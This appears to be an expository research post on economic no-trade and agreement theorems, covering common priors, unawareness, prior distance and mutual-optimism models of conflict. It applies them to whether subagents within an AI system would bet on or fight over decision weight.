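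A slightly more sophisticated John asks what he could learn from David's acceptance. John knows x is 3 or 4. David would think his chance of winning was 2/3 if x were 3 and 5/9 if x were 4, so David would accept either way. John concludes that he would learn nothing from David's acceptance and takes the bet. David reasons in the same way and takes it too.

Each man wrongly treats the other as naive. If x is 1, David knows it and refuses. So if John sees {1, 2} and David accepts, x must be 2, where John wins only a quarter of the time, and John should refuse. By the same argument, John refuses if x is 5, so David should refuse whenever he sees {4, 5}. John actually sees {3, 4}. David will accept only if he sees {2, 3}, so the bet can take effect only if x is 3, where each man wins half the time. John no longer expects to gain, and any aversion to risk makes him refuse.

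At x = 3, each man knows that both would accept if they were naive. But John cannot rule out that x is 4, and if it were, David could not rule out 5, where John would refuse. So John does not know that David knows that John would accept. Morris notes that no fixed number of levels of "everyone knows that everyone knows" is enough to prevent trade.

Private information can change prices even if nobody trades. Suppose a market sells two claims at the same initial price, one that pays a dollar if θ = 1 and one that pays a dollar if θ = 2. If x is 4, the signal is three times as likely under θ = 1 as under θ = 2. Milgrom and Stokey prove that there is always an equilibrium in which prices fully reflect such evidence, so the first claim would then cost three times as much as the second. John gave θ = 1 a probability of 2/3 based on his own information, but he can infer from the price change that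 the probability is 3/4, and he no longer needs his own signal.

Milgrom and Stokey leave open why traders would gather information if they cannot profit from it, and how that information would reach prices if informed traders do not trade. A subagent that had to use computation to learn something would likewise have no incentive to learn it, unless it could use the knowledge for something other than a bet.

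### Agreement about signals

Concordant beliefs are a weaker requirement than a common prior. They require the parties to agree only on how likely each signal is given θ, while a common prior also requires them to agree on how likely each θ is.

Suppose John thinks θ = 1 and θ = 2 are equally likely, while David thinks θ = 2 is three times as likely as θ = 1. They will want to bet before any news arrives. If both are risk-averse, they bet until neither wants to bet more, with John gaining if θ = 1 and losing if θ = 2. Then they both see a signal that is three times as likely under θ = 1 as under θ = 2. John's odds on θ = 1 move from 1:1 to 3:1, and David's move from 1:3 to 1:1. Both beliefs have changed a good deal, but John's odds are still three times David's. Their bet already reflects that difference, so neither wants to change it.

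Subagents can therefore disagree about the world and still have no reason to make new bets, as long as they have already made the bets their initial disagreements warranted and agree on what signals mean. When the news is public, a weaker condition than concordance is enough. Milgrom and Stokey show that parties with smooth, concave utilities will not trade further if and only if they agree how strongly each signal favours one θ over another. For example, John could think a signal is twice as likely as David does, provided he thinks so under every θ.

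Morris gives an example in which agreement about θ is not enough to prevent a bet. Alice and Bob both think that two states, L and H, are equally likely. Alice will see a signal that she thinks is right with probability 3/4 and Bob thinks is right with probability 2/3. They agree that Alice will predict the state, and that Bob will pay her $24 if she is right but collect $60 if she is wrong. Alice expects to gain 3/4 × 24 − 1/4 × 60 = $3. Bob expects to gain 1/3 × 60 − 2/3 × 24 = $4, though Morris's slide puts it at $2. They bet because they disagree about how good Alice's evidence is. Two subagents could do the same if one trusted its own detector more than the other subagent trusted that detector.

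A fuller initial contract could cover this disagreement too. Dow, Werlang and Madrigal, in *Preferences, common knowledge and speculative trade*, study complete contracts, whose terms can depend on anything that might happen, including which signals arrive. If it is common knowledge that such a contract is ex ante efficient, new information leads to no further trade, even if the parties are not risk-averse and disagree about what the information means. The only assumption about preferences is that each party's utility adds up across states. Alice and Bob would already have made their bet, with a clause for each possible signal. But the number of clauses grows with the number of signals, so parties who disagree more about evidence have to write down more in advance.

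### Whether subagents would meet the conditions

Risk aversion depends on what the subagents stake. Suppose three subagents each have a third of the decision weight, and any subagent with more than half controls the system. Two of them could toss a coin for their combined weight. Each would go from no chance of control to an even chance, so both might like the gamble even with identical beliefs. The third would lose from it without taking part. Milgrom and Stokey's model also assumes that each party cares only about its own holdings, but a transfer of decision weight can affect everyone in the system.

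The common knowledge condition is easier to approximate. A central process could carry out a trade only when every subagent accepts, and put the result on a shared record. But if a message takes either one or two seconds to arrive and the recipient does not know when it was sent, its content may never become common knowledge in the standard sense. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2024) proposes a looser definition. When the sender sends the message, she knows that the recipient will know its content when he receives it. When he receives it, he knows that she knew this when she sent it, and so on. The paper proves an agreement theorem under this definition, so subagents that run at different speeds may still come close enough to common knowledge.

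Doubts about rationality may be more serious. According to *Common Beliefs and the Existence of Speculative Trade* (Neeman 1996), arbitrarily large trades can be common p-belief for p close to 1 if traders have even very small doubts about one another's rationality. Monderer and Samet's limit on how far opinions can differ does not limit the stakes. If two risk-neutral parties' probabilities differ by only 0.01, a bet at odds between those probabilities gives both an expected gain, and doubling the stake doubles that gain.

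Ex ante efficiency looks like the most doubtful condition. Milgrom and Stokey expect it because of an earlier round of trading on complete, competitive markets, and training has no obvious equivalent. Training adjusts a network to improve the whole system's score, and an allocation of influence can be good for that score even if every subagent would prefer a different one. The pizza committee began with an allocation that both members had reason to change, since John and David each stood to gain if they sometimes waived a veto. A training process that scored the committee only on how quickly it placed orders might well leave the vetoes unchanged.

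The allocation might still be efficient, for two reasons. Subagents that can make contracts have an incentive to remove inefficiencies themselves, as *Why Not Subagents?* argued. And if every subagent cares only about the training score, an allocation that maximises the expected score is efficient for all of them, though they would then have little conflict. Neither reason applies well to subagents that have different goals and cannot make contracts during training. Even an allocation that was efficient for the training data could be inefficient on new kinds of problems.

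When the starting allocation is inefficient, the parties trade. Like the swap of vetoes, these trades need not be speculative bets, though some could look much like them. Milgrom and Stokey point out that when some θ-trades are unavailable, parties may bet on x as an imperfect substitute. Suppose David wants more influence on days when the anchovies are fresh, but the system can adjust influence only according to a delivery log. A wager on the log would give him some of what he wants. An observer who saw the wager could not conclude that David and John had different priors, or even different information.

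The value of decision weight also depends on what its holder does with it. Milgrom and Stokey's model leaves out assets of this kind. Bond and Eraslan (2007) show in *Information-based trade* that private information can lead to trade in such assets between parties who have a common prior and no interest in insurance.

In their example, a seller owns an asset, and θ is equally likely to be a or b. The asset is worth 2 to an owner who takes action A when θ is a, and 1 to an owner who takes action B when θ is b. The wrong action makes it worthless. The buyer and seller are equally competent, and each privately sees a signal that is right with probability 3/4. The buyer offers 0.8 whichever signal he sees.

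A seller whose signal points to a would choose A and expect 3/4 × 2 = 1.5, so she keeps the asset. A seller whose signal points to b would choose B and expect only 0.75, so she sells. If she accepts, the buyer therefore learns that her signal points to b. If his own signal points to a, the two signals cancel out, and he chooses A and expects 1. If his signal also points to b, he chooses B and expects 0.9. Both figures are above the price he paid.

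Both sides gain because the buyer ends up with two signals, while the seller would have acted on only one. When she sells, the asset is worth about 0.94 on average to him and 0.75 to her. The exchange creates value, unlike a wager on Michael Jackson's birthday, but the parties would have no reason to make it if they had the same information. Subagents with a common prior might pass influence to one another for the same reason, and the whole system could make better decisions as a result.

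### Failing to notice what did not happen

Modeling a party's information as a partition assumes that the party draws every conclusion its evidence allows, including conclusions from the absence of a signal. Geanakoplos (2021) drops this assumption in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, first written in 1989. He imagines scientists who would notice gamma rays if the ozone layer were decaying, but who never think to look for them. If the layer is decaying, they see the rays and know it, but if it is intact, they don't notice the absence of rays and remain in doubt. A subagent that responded to an alarm but learned nothing from its absence would have the same defect.

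This kind of error can lead agents to bet even when they have a common prior. In one of his examples there are three states, a, b and c, with probabilities 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. We can picture John with two detectors, one that fires unless the state is c and another that fires unless it is a. In state b both fire, and he knows the state. In state a only the first fires, so he rules out c, but he does not notice that the second is silent and still thinks b possible. In state c he similarly rules out a but still thinks b possible, because he does not notice that the first is silent. David has no information about the state.

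They consider a bet in which John wins a dollar from David in state b and loses a dollar to him in a or c. John accepts in a and c because in each he gives b a probability of 3/5, and he accepts in b because he is certain to win. David also accepts in every state, so their willingness to bet is common knowledge. John loses an average of 1/7 of a dollar to David each time, even though John always knows more.

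In another example, three states are equally likely, and John is offered a bet that wins him 3 in state c but loses him 2 in a or b. He learns nothing in a or c, but in b he can rule out a. When he learns nothing, he refuses the bet because he would lose on average. In b, he thinks b and c are equally likely and accepts, though he is certain to lose. He doesn't realise that he can rule out a only when the state is b. David is happy to offer the bet every time, because John accepts only when David will win.

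But many errors do no such harm. If John has the ozone scientists' defect and David has no information, they will not bet against each other in equilibrium at any stakes. Suppose John would win 1 if the layer is decaying and lose 2 if it is intact. He would bet only when he knew it was decaying, so David would refuse. If John would instead lose only 1/2 when the layer is intact, he would always bet, but David would lose on average and so would still refuse.

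Geanakoplos works out exactly how much rationality is needed to prevent bets in equilibrium, whatever the stakes. A party must never rule out the true state. It must also know what it knows, which John failed to do when he could rule out state a only in state b. Finally, if two sets of states it might consider possible overlap, one must contain the other. Geanakoplos interprets this nesting as a property of memory, where the party may remember more or less but always in the same order. John with his two detectors breaks the nesting condition, because {a, b} and {b, c} overlap and neither contains the other. If one party fails any of these conditions, some choice of opponents, probabilities and stakes will produce a bet.

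Ruling out a bet that is common knowledge takes less rationality, and ruling out a known disagreement takes less still. John with his two detectors could not have a commonly known disagreement with David about a probability, even though it can be common knowledge that they are betting. The addition over cells shows why. The sets {a, b} and {b, c} count b twice, so we have to subtract {b} once to count every state once. If John's posterior is the same number in all three sets, we can add and subtract the equations, and that number must also be the probability over all three states. If he is willing to bet, we know only that his expected gain is at least zero in each set, and subtracting such inequalities doesn't show that his overall expected gain is at least zero. Weighted by probability, his gains are 1/7 in {a, b}, 1/7 in {b, c} and 3/7 in {b}. The first two minus the third gives −1/7,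 so he loses 1/7 on average.

Geanakoplos also proves that any game with errors of this kind is equivalent to one in which the parties process information perfectly but may have different priors. So two subagents could leave training with a common prior and still act as if their priors differed, because one ignores silence. Training gives some protection against this, since a network that ignored informative silences would predict badly on data where they mattered. The protection is weaker when a silence becomes informative only after training.

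### Possibilities a party has never thought of

A party may also lack the concept of something that matters. It is then unaware of the possibility rather than uncertain about it, and assigns it no probability at all. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2013) found in *Unawareness, beliefs, and speculative trade* that a common prior does not rule out every speculative trade between parties who are unaware of different things.

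Suppose John owns a firm that would ordinarily be worth 100. He knows that a lawsuit might reduce its value by 20, but has never thought of an invention that might increase it by 20. David knows about the invention but has never thought of the lawsuit. Each gives the possibility he knows about a probability of 1/2. They have a common prior in the sense that their beliefs come from one distribution over all four combinations of lawsuit and invention, with each man leaving out the possibility he has not thought of.

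John values the firm at 90 and David values it at 110, so both strictly prefer a sale at 100. John thinks David, who has never heard of the lawsuit, values the firm at exactly 100 and is willing but indifferent. David likewise thinks John values it at 100 and is willing but indifferent. Each is certain that the other is willing, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. With full awareness and a common prior, parties who shared this certainty would have to be indifferent to the sale.

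Heifetz and colleagues also prove that it cannot be common certainty that both parties strictly prefer the trade. Meier and Schipper (2014), in *Speculative Trade under Unawareness*, extend this result to infinitely many states and conclude that arbitrarily small transaction costs rule out the speculation. Suppose the sale costs John and David 1 each. At a price of 100, David would pay 101 in total for a firm that John believes David values at 100, so John expects him to refuse. At a price of 99, John would no longer expect David to refuse, but David would expect John to refuse, since John would receive only 98.

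These results apply when willingness to trade is common certainty. *Speculation under unawareness* finds that when common knowledge is not assumed, unawareness can generate speculation unless the parties' awareness meets stronger conditions. Subagents that each lack different concepts might therefore bet even if each change of influence had a small cost.

They might also become suspicious. If David pays 101, John has reason to think David knows of something he does not. Meier and Schipper describe an argument by Grant and Quiggin that people should infer from past surprises that they are probably unaware of something now, which may make them reluctant to speculate. A subagent could learn the same caution only if its training included such surprises and it kept some trace of them.

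## Theorems on different priors: when a bet exists and how large it can be

A common prior rules out speculative bets between parties who are fully rational and fully aware. Conversely, on a finite state space, if no common prior fits the parties' posteriors, there is a bet that every party expects to gain from, whatever its private information. Subagents without a common prior therefore always have something to bet on, though the bet may be too small to matter.

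### A ticket on matching types

Suppose John and David are subagents, and each has a type, A or B, that only he knows. A type is a label for private information, so John's two types correspond to the two cells of his partition. John assigns probability 0.8 to their types matching and David assigns 0.6, whatever type each of them has.

| State | John's type | David's type | John's probability for the state, given his type | David's probability for the state, given his type |
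|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | A | A | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| AB | A | B | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| BA | B | A | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| BB | B | B | 0.8 | 0.6 |

David offers John a ticket that pays $1 if their types match, at a price of $0.70. John values the ticket at $0.80 and David expects to pay out $0.60, so each expects to gain $0.10. Each would accept whatever his type, which makes their willingness common knowledge. Because neither learns anything from the other's acceptance, the reasoning that stopped the bet in Milgrom and Stokey's example does not apply.

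No common prior fits these posteriors. Under a common prior, the probability of a match would have to equal both the average of John's posteriors over his types, which is 0.8, and the average of David's, which is 0.6.

John is the buyer in all four states, including the two in which he loses. This fits a general pattern that *Disagreement, Information, and Trade* finds when priors differ, in which the disagreement determines the direction of trade and private information does not.

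An outsider who knows neither type could buy a ticket from David at $0.65, sell it to John at $0.75, and keep $0.10 in every state. In *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, Morris (2020) proves that an uninformed outsider can always find bets that the parties will accept and that earn him an expected profit, unless his prior is a common prior for everyone involved.

### The proof by separating convex sets

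Stephen Morris proved the equivalence in his doctoral thesis in 1991. He published it in an appendix to *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information* (1994), and Morris recalls that he "foolishly" attached little importance to it. He credits Robert Nau and Kevin McCardle with an earlier argument that implied the result. Yossi Feinberg later proved it independently. The proof that is easiest to picture comes from Samet (1998), in *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets*. For two parties it goes like this:

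1. A probability distribution over four states is a list of four numbers that add up to one, so we can plot it as a point in a solid tetrahedron.
2. John's posteriors leave open how likely he was to be type A. Every answer gives a possible prior, so his possible priors are all the mixtures of his two posteriors. They form the line segment between them. With more types, the mixtures fill a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points.
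3. David's possible priors form another segment. A common prior is a point that lies on both.
4. If the segments don't meet, a flat plane fits between them. A plane amounts to one number for each state and a cutoff. Distributions on one side give the numbers an average above the cutoff, and distributions on the other side give an average below it.
5. Treat the numbers as the payoffs of a ticket and the cutoff as its price. Every possible prior of John's, including both his posteriors, values the ticket above the price. Every possible prior of David's values it below the price. So both want to trade, whatever their types.

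For the matching types, the plane contains all distributions that assign probability 0.7 to a match. The ticket at $0.70 has zero expected profit under exactly these distributions.

The other direction follows from the same averaging as the no-trade theorem. If the segments share a point, a bet that both men liked whatever their types would give both a positive expected gain under the shared prior. That is impossible, because one man's gain is the other's loss.

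Samet had to extend the usual separation theorem to cover more than two parties, because several convex sets can overlap in pairs without having a point in common. Suppose there are three states and three subagents. The first recognises state 1 when it occurs, and otherwise thinks state 2 twice as likely as state 3. The second recognises state 2, and otherwise thinks state 3 twice as likely as state 1. The third recognises state 3, and otherwise thinks state 1 twice as likely as state 2. The first two could share a prior with probabilities 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7, and by symmetry the other pairs could share priors too. No single prior fits all three, because state 2 would have to be twice as likely as state 3, which would have to be twice as likely as state 1, which would have to be twice as likely as state 2. All three therefore want this bet:

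| State | First subagent | Second subagent | Third subagent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −3 | +2 |
| 2 | +2 | +1 | −3 |
| 3 | −3 | +2 | +1 |

Each subagent gains 1 for certain in the state it recognises, and expects to gain 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 3 = 1/3 otherwise. An observer who checked the subagents in pairs would find no bet.

The exact equivalence depends on what counts as a bet. Suppose David sees the next pizza offer, while John is certain without looking that it will be pepperoni. John would promise David $1 if it is anchovy, since he expects to lose nothing. David expects to gain if he sees anchovy and to lose nothing otherwise. Yet they have a common prior, which gives pepperoni probability 1. *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior* (Hellman and Pintér, 2026) distinguishes bets like this from bets in which everyone always expects a strict gain. A common prior rules out the strict-gain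 bets. To rule out bets like John's promise as well, it must give every type a positive probability.

### The test needs only posteriors

*Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (Hellman and Pintér, 2024) gives an example in which two parties start with different probabilities and still cannot bet. There are five states. John's partition is {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5} and David's is {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5}. David starts by giving each state probability 1/5, while John gives 1/6 to each of the first three and 1/4 to each of the last two. After John learns his cell, he thinks the states in it are equally likely, as he would if he had started with David's probabilities. The uniform distribution is therefore a common prior for their posteriors, even though John did not start with it.

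Before any information arrived, John and David could have bet on whether the state was one of the first three, since John gave this probability 1/2 and David gave it 3/5. Once John knows his cell, he knows whether the state is one of the first three, and he and David have no other disagreement to bet on. Some differences in subagents' starting probabilities could therefore support a bet early in training but not later.

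An investigator who knew the subagents' partitions and posteriors could apply the test without knowing how the subagents were trained. But finding that a common prior fits would not show that they started from it.

Morris points out that if having a common prior means only that no bet can be commonly acceptable, the no-trade theorem becomes circular, because its premise and its conclusion are both that the parties cannot commonly accept a bet. The theorem is informative only if we have an independent reason to expect a common prior, and shared training might be one.

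Samet also found a test that recovers the common prior when there is one. One chain starts with John's probability of a match, followed by David's expectation of John's answer, then John's expectation of David's answer, and so on. A second chain starts with David. For the matching types, the first chain stays at 0.8 and the second at 0.6. Hellman (2012), in *Common Priors and Uncommon Priors*, explains that a common prior exists if and only if, for every quantity, both chains settle on the same value, which is the quantity's expectation under the common prior.

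### How easily a common prior disappears

We can also check for a common prior by comparing the odds between neighbouring states. John thinks AA is 4 times as likely as AB. David thinks AB is 2/3 as likely as BB. John thinks BB is 4 times as likely as BA, and David thinks BA is 2/3 as likely as AA. This brings us back to AA, so under a common prior the four ratios would multiply to 1, but they multiply to 64/9.

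Whenever the states form a loop like this, a common prior exists only if the posteriors satisfy an exact equation, and almost any small change to the posteriors breaks that equation. If there is no loop, a common prior always exists, because we can start at one state and work outwards, setting each new state's probability from its ratio to the previous one's.

Hellman and Samet showed that you can tell which case applies by counting cells. Suppose the meet of two parties' partitions has a single cell. If the partitions have one more cell in total than there are states, every possible set of posteriors has a common prior. If they have fewer, the posteriors with a common prior form a nowhere dense set, meaning that any region of possible posteriors, however small, contains a smaller region where no common prior exists. John and David have four states and four cells in total, one fewer than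 the five needed to guarantee a common prior.

Even if a noisy training process gave subagents nearly the same beliefs, small independent errors in their posteriors would usually mean that no common prior fits them exactly. The equivalence theorem implies that a bet would then exist. Whether the subagents would bother to make it depends on how far their posteriors are from fitting a common prior.

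### Almost common priors

Hellman measures how far the parties are from having a common prior, and calls this the prior distance. He uses it to dispute the claim that almost anything can happen without a common prior, which economists sometimes make in defense of the common prior assumption. For two parties, John and David, the distance is based on the possible prior of John's and the possible prior of David's that are closest to each other. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities these two priors give each state.

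For the matching types, the closest pair is the following:

| | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John's possible prior | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| David's possible prior | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Midpoint | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The differences add up to 0.4, so the prior distance is 0.2. The midpoint is an almost common prior, a distribution that comes as close as possible to fitting both sets of posteriors. With more than two parties, Hellman looks for the distribution with the smallest average distance from the parties' possible priors.

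He proves that the prior distance exceeds a number δ if and only if there is a bet in which each party's best and worst outcomes are at most $2 apart and each party expects to gain more than $δ whatever its information. If the best and worst outcomes are at most $1 apart, the parties cannot all be sure of expecting more than half the prior distance. For John and David that limit is $0.10, which is what each expects from the ticket, so no other bet of the same size could guarantee both of them a higher expected gain.

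If two parties' posteriors for an event are common knowledge, they differ by at most the prior distance. For example, every possible prior of John's assigns probability 0.8 to a match and every possible prior of David's assigns it 0.6, so any prior of John's is at least 0.2 from any prior of David's. When the prior distance is zero, the posteriors must be equal, which is Aumann's theorem.

New information can reduce the prior distance but never increase it, because more precise private information can only enlarge the set of priors compatible with a party's posteriors. For two parties whose posteriors give positive probability to every state in their cells, Hellman shows that a common prior must exist after at most m − c + 1 refinements, where m is the number of states and c is the total number of cells at the start. This limit doesn't depend on the initial prior distance.

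John and David need only one refinement to have a common prior. If John also learns David's type whenever his own type is A, their partitions have five cells in total, and these no longer form a loop. A prior that gives AA, AB, BA and BB probabilities of 9/55, 16/55, 6/55 and 24/55 fits both their posteriors. David still assigns probability 0.6 to a match, and John still assigns it 0.8 when his type is B, but there is no longer a bet that both expect to gain from in every state.

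### Refusing a trade whatever the priors

The refined example also shows how rational parties can refuse a trade without relying on any particular prior. In state AB, John knows that the types don't match, so he won't buy the ticket. If David is type B, he realises that John would buy only in BB, where David would have to pay out, so he won't sell. If John is type B, he realises that David would sell only in BA, where the ticket is worthless, so he won't buy. In the remaining state, AA, David realises that John would buy only because John knows he will win, so David won't sell.

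In *No trade and yes trade theorems for heterogeneous priors*, Gizatulina and Hellman (2019) argue much more broadly that the classical no-trade theorem holds even when priors differ, as long as rationality is common knowledge. Trade becomes acceptable to both parties once either assigns even a slight probability to the other being irrational. They also bound how much parties can disagree when they have different priors and only common p-belief.

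The original ticket seems to contradict their theorem, since it is common knowledge between two rational parties that both expect to gain from it. But Hellman and Pintér, citing Gizatulina and Hellman, note that "no trade" and "no betting" are not quite the same, though many people treat them as synonyms. So the theorem should not be read as ruling out wagers like the ticket, and it doesn't undermine the equivalence between a common prior and the absence of bets.

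In *No Trade Under Verifiable Information*, Galanis (2025) proposes threshold verifiability as a condition on private information that prevents trade for every set of priors. Given the values that common knowledge leaves possible, a security is threshold verifiable if there is a threshold such that one party would know in one state that the value is above it and in another state that the value is below it. The condition also holds if the value is already common knowledge.

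Suppose an oil well is worth $0, $4 million, $6 million or $10 million. David, an expert, has a test that tells him whether the value is above or below $5 million, which makes the well threshold verifiable. Whatever his prior, he values the well at no more than $4 million after a bad test and at least $6 million after a good one, so his valuation cannot be common knowledge unless the test result is. Galanis defines commonly known trade as trade in which the parties' exact valuations differ and are common knowledge, so threshold verifiability is enough to rule it out. If the security is worth a different amount in every state, threshold verifiability is also necessary, because whenever it fails, some set of priors produces commonly known trade.

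The parties can have common knowledge that they disagree about a value even if they could work it out by pooling what they know. Galanis shows this with an example that has the same structure as the matching types. John and David could tell together whether their types match, but neither can ever tell alone.

The condition can also stop holding as the parties learn. Galanis adds a fifth state in which the security has its highest value and one party knows it. At first this prevents commonly known trade. But if the fifth state has not occurred, that party's first announcement reveals that it has not. The remaining four states have the original structure, and the two parties can disagree forever.

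A more serious limit is that the definition of trade is much narrower than the idea of a bet that both parties expect to win. Suppose John owns the oil well, thinks it is worth $2 million on average, and cannot see the test. After a bad test, David is 90% sure the well is worth $4 million rather than nothing, so he values it at $3.6 million. After a good test, he values it at $6 million or more. At a price of $3 million, David wants to buy and John wants to sell, whatever the test shows. Their willingness is common knowledge even though David's exact valuation is not. Threshold verifiability therefore doesn't rule out every bet between subagents with different priors.

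They might still be unable to settle a bet. If the ticket on matching types paid out according to what John and David reported, David would have a reason to lie. He thinks John probably shares his type, so misreporting his own would make a reported mismatch more likely. John would foresee this and refuse to buy. Morris reports that fewer differences in priors lead to trade when signals are private and the terms have to give everyone a reason to report honestly. Subagents could avoid the problem if the system kept a record of their types that they could not falsify.

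### Infinitely many states

The equivalence can fail when there are infinitely many states. Suppose every whole number, positive or negative, is a state. John can't distinguish each even number from the next odd number, and David can't distinguish each odd number from the next even number. Each thinks his two possibilities are equally likely. A common prior would have to give every number the same probability, which is impossible because infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to one.

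John now pays David if the number is even, and David pays John if it is odd. The stake rises slightly with each number but always stays between $1 and $2. Each man has an even chance of winning, and he always wins on the larger of the two numbers, where the stake is higher, so both expect a small gain in every state. This would fail with finitely many states, because at the highest or lowest number someone would know he was about to lose, or the stakes would have to stop rising.

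In this example, equal weights on all the numbers would fit both men's beliefs, but the weights add up to infinity. Hellman finds that when such weights exist but a true common prior does not, a bet with limited stakes may or may not exist. In larger spaces, the usual equivalence needs extra assumptions. Hellman and Pintér prove a version that works more generally, but sometimes no probability distribution can represent the consistency it requires, so they prefer to speak of consistent beliefs rather than a common prior. A machine with finite memory has finitely many states, so these complications matter mainly for idealised models of subagents.

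### How much betting a small difference allows

If the parties are risk-neutral and can stake as much as they like, even a tiny prior distance allows unlimited expected gains. Limited budgets cap these gains. At a prior distance of one in a billion, for example, two parties can each expect to gain 5 cents only if the bet's best and worst outcomes differ by $100 million. Hellman uses a similar example to argue that the prior distance can limit betting in practice.

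A fixed transaction cost discourages small bets, but parties with enough to stake can make a bet large enough to cover it. A cost that grows with the stakes can prevent betting altogether. If John and David each had to pay $0.10 per ticket, neither would expect to gain from any number of tickets. If their beliefs were closer, a smaller fee would be enough to prevent the bet.

Risk aversion usually makes bets smaller without eliminating them, because people with smooth utility functions are almost risk-neutral about very small gambles. Suppose John and David each have $100, no other risks, and utility equal to the logarithm of their money. At $0.70 a ticket, each wants to trade about 48 tickets. If their types match, John ends with about $114 and David with $86. If not, John ends with $67 and David with $133. Each expects to gain about $4.76.

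Now suppose their probabilities of a match are 0.705 and 0.695. At the same price they trade only about 2.4 tickets, and each expects to gain just over 1 cent. Their disagreement is 20 times smaller, but the expected gain is 400 times smaller, because they trade fewer tickets and expect to gain less on each. A fixed cost of 2 cents would now stop them from betting. Risk aversion and modest costs can therefore prevent a bet together even when neither would do so alone.

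Subagents that stake decision weight also have limited budgets. If the total weight is 1, the largest expected gain that a bet can guarantee each of two subagents, under its own prior, is half their prior distance. For a prior distance of 0.01, that is 0.005 of the total weight, which could be too little to justify even a small amount of computation.

But the prior distance has to cover everything the subagents might bet on, because small differences can add up. Suppose one subagent gives each of 10,000 independent events a probability of 0.50, and another gives each 0.51. A bet on any single event is hardly worth making. But the first subagent puts the probability that more than 5,050 of the events happen at about 0.16, and the second puts it at about 0.84. So a slight but consistent difference in priors can support a large bet if the subagents can bet on many events at once.

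## Models of conflict: when optimism on both sides leads to a costly fight

A bet moves resources from one subagent to another, but a contest destroys some of those resources. If John and David bet on the next pizza offer, their combined resources stay the same, whereas if they block each other's requests until one of them gives up, both lose time.

Models of conflict come from the study of war, lawsuits and wage bargaining. Applying them to subagents assumes that subagents can interfere with each other but lose something by doing so, that they have beliefs about who would win, and that they will keep to any division they agree on. Governments often cannot trust each other to keep such agreements, which is a separate cause of war. A program that runs both subagents might be able to enforce their agreements.

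### The condition for a fight

Suppose John and David both want a block of processor time worth 1. They can divide it or fight over it. Each loses 0.1 by fighting, and the winner gets the whole block. John thinks he would win with probability 0.7, and David thinks he would win with probability 0.6. John therefore expects 0.6 from a fight and David expects 0.5, and neither will accept a smaller share. Their demands add up to 1.1, so no division satisfies both.

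If their chances add up to 1, a peaceful division always exists. With chances of 0.7 and 0.3, John demands at least 0.6 and David at least 0.2. The remaining 0.2 is what they would have lost by fighting, and they can share it however they like.

Mutual optimism is the state in which the parties' estimates of their own chances add up to more than one. It rules out every division only if the excess is greater than the total cost of fighting:

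p₁ + p₂ − 1 > c₁ + c₂

If John and David estimate their chances of winning at 0.6 and 0.55, the sum exceeds one by 0.15. This is less than the total cost of fighting, 0.2, so they could still divide the block equally. Division can fail even when one of them thinks he will probably lose. Estimates of 0.45 and 0.8 exceed one by 0.25, which is more than the total cost, so no division would be acceptable to both.

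Yildiz (2010), in *Bargaining with Optimism*, gives the same condition for lawsuits. If the award would be $100,000 and the two sides' legal costs add up to $20,000, they go to court when the plaintiff's estimate of the probability that the plaintiff wins exceeds the defendant's by more than 0.2. He also describes Andreoni and Madoff's result that optimistic parties settle more often when judges can award part of the sum, in proportion to the strength of the case. The parties then disagree less about the expected award than they would if the winner took everything. By the same reasoning, subagents would have less cause to fight if control could be divided than if the winner took all of it.

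A fight caused by different priors is partly a very wasteful way to settle a bet. Suppose the system could simulate the contest for free and give the block to the simulated winner. John would expect 0.7 and David 0.6, so both would prefer the simulation to the fight. They would still be speculating against each other, but without destroying anything.

### When a fight needs both sides' consent

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Private information seems able to cause such a disagreement, since each government knows things about its own army that its rival does not. In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue that private information cannot explain war in this way if the parties are rational, share a common prior, and must both choose to fight.

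A dice game illustrates the argument. John and David each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other, and each pays a small cost, say 0.1. If either refuses, nothing happens.

If John is naive, he plays when he rolls 4 or more. A 4 beats three of David's possible rolls, loses to two and ties with one, for an average gain of 1/6 before the cost. But if David also plays only with 4 or more, John can at best tie with a 4, so he should refuse. David reasons the same way, so each now plays only with a 5 or a 6. A 5 can then at best tie, so each should play only with a 6. But two 6s always tie, and both would pay the cost for nothing, so neither ever plays.

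The theorem covers any game with these features:

- The sides have a common prior, and partitions describe their information.
- Each side has an action that guarantees a settlement, whatever the other does.
- The terms of the settlement can depend on the state, but not on how the sides behaved.
- A fight is costly in every state, and both sides know when one is about to happen.

Under these conditions no equilibrium includes a fight. The proof adds up expectations over information cells, as the no-trade proof does. Averaged over the states in which the two sides fight, each side's chance of winning would have to exceed its share of the settlement by at least the cost of fighting. This is impossible because the two chances add up to one, and so do the two shares. Unlike in Milgrom and Stokey's model, the outcomes of both fighting and settling can be uncertain here, because each side may also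 have private information about the settlement.

Fey and Ramsay prove that two sides who sometimes irrationally ignore bad news still won't fight, provided they never rule out the true state and their information has the nested structure that Geanakoplos described. The information John gets from his two detectors lacks that structure. Suppose he would win a fight in state b, where both detectors fire, and lose in the other two states. He always puts his chance of winning at 3/5 or more, while David puts his own at 4/7. If a fight costs each side 0.05 of the prize and a settlement would give each side half, both prefer to fight in every state. Fey and Ramsay's own version of this example allows a narrower range of settlements, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.

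Different priors can also make a fight possible again. With their original estimates of 0.7 and 0.6, John and David would both choose to fight if the settlement gave John between 0.5 and 0.6 of the block. But if it gave him 0.7, he would take it, and David would have to accept 0.3 even though he expected 0.5 from a fight.

### When one side can start it

Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object to this power to impose peace. They give a case in which nobody has private information. Each side has an even chance of winning and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 1/4, so both expect 1/4 from a fight. The settlement gives one side 4/5 and the other 1/5. The second side would rather fight, but the first can prevent it by choosing to settle, so peace holds for a reason unrelated to optimism.

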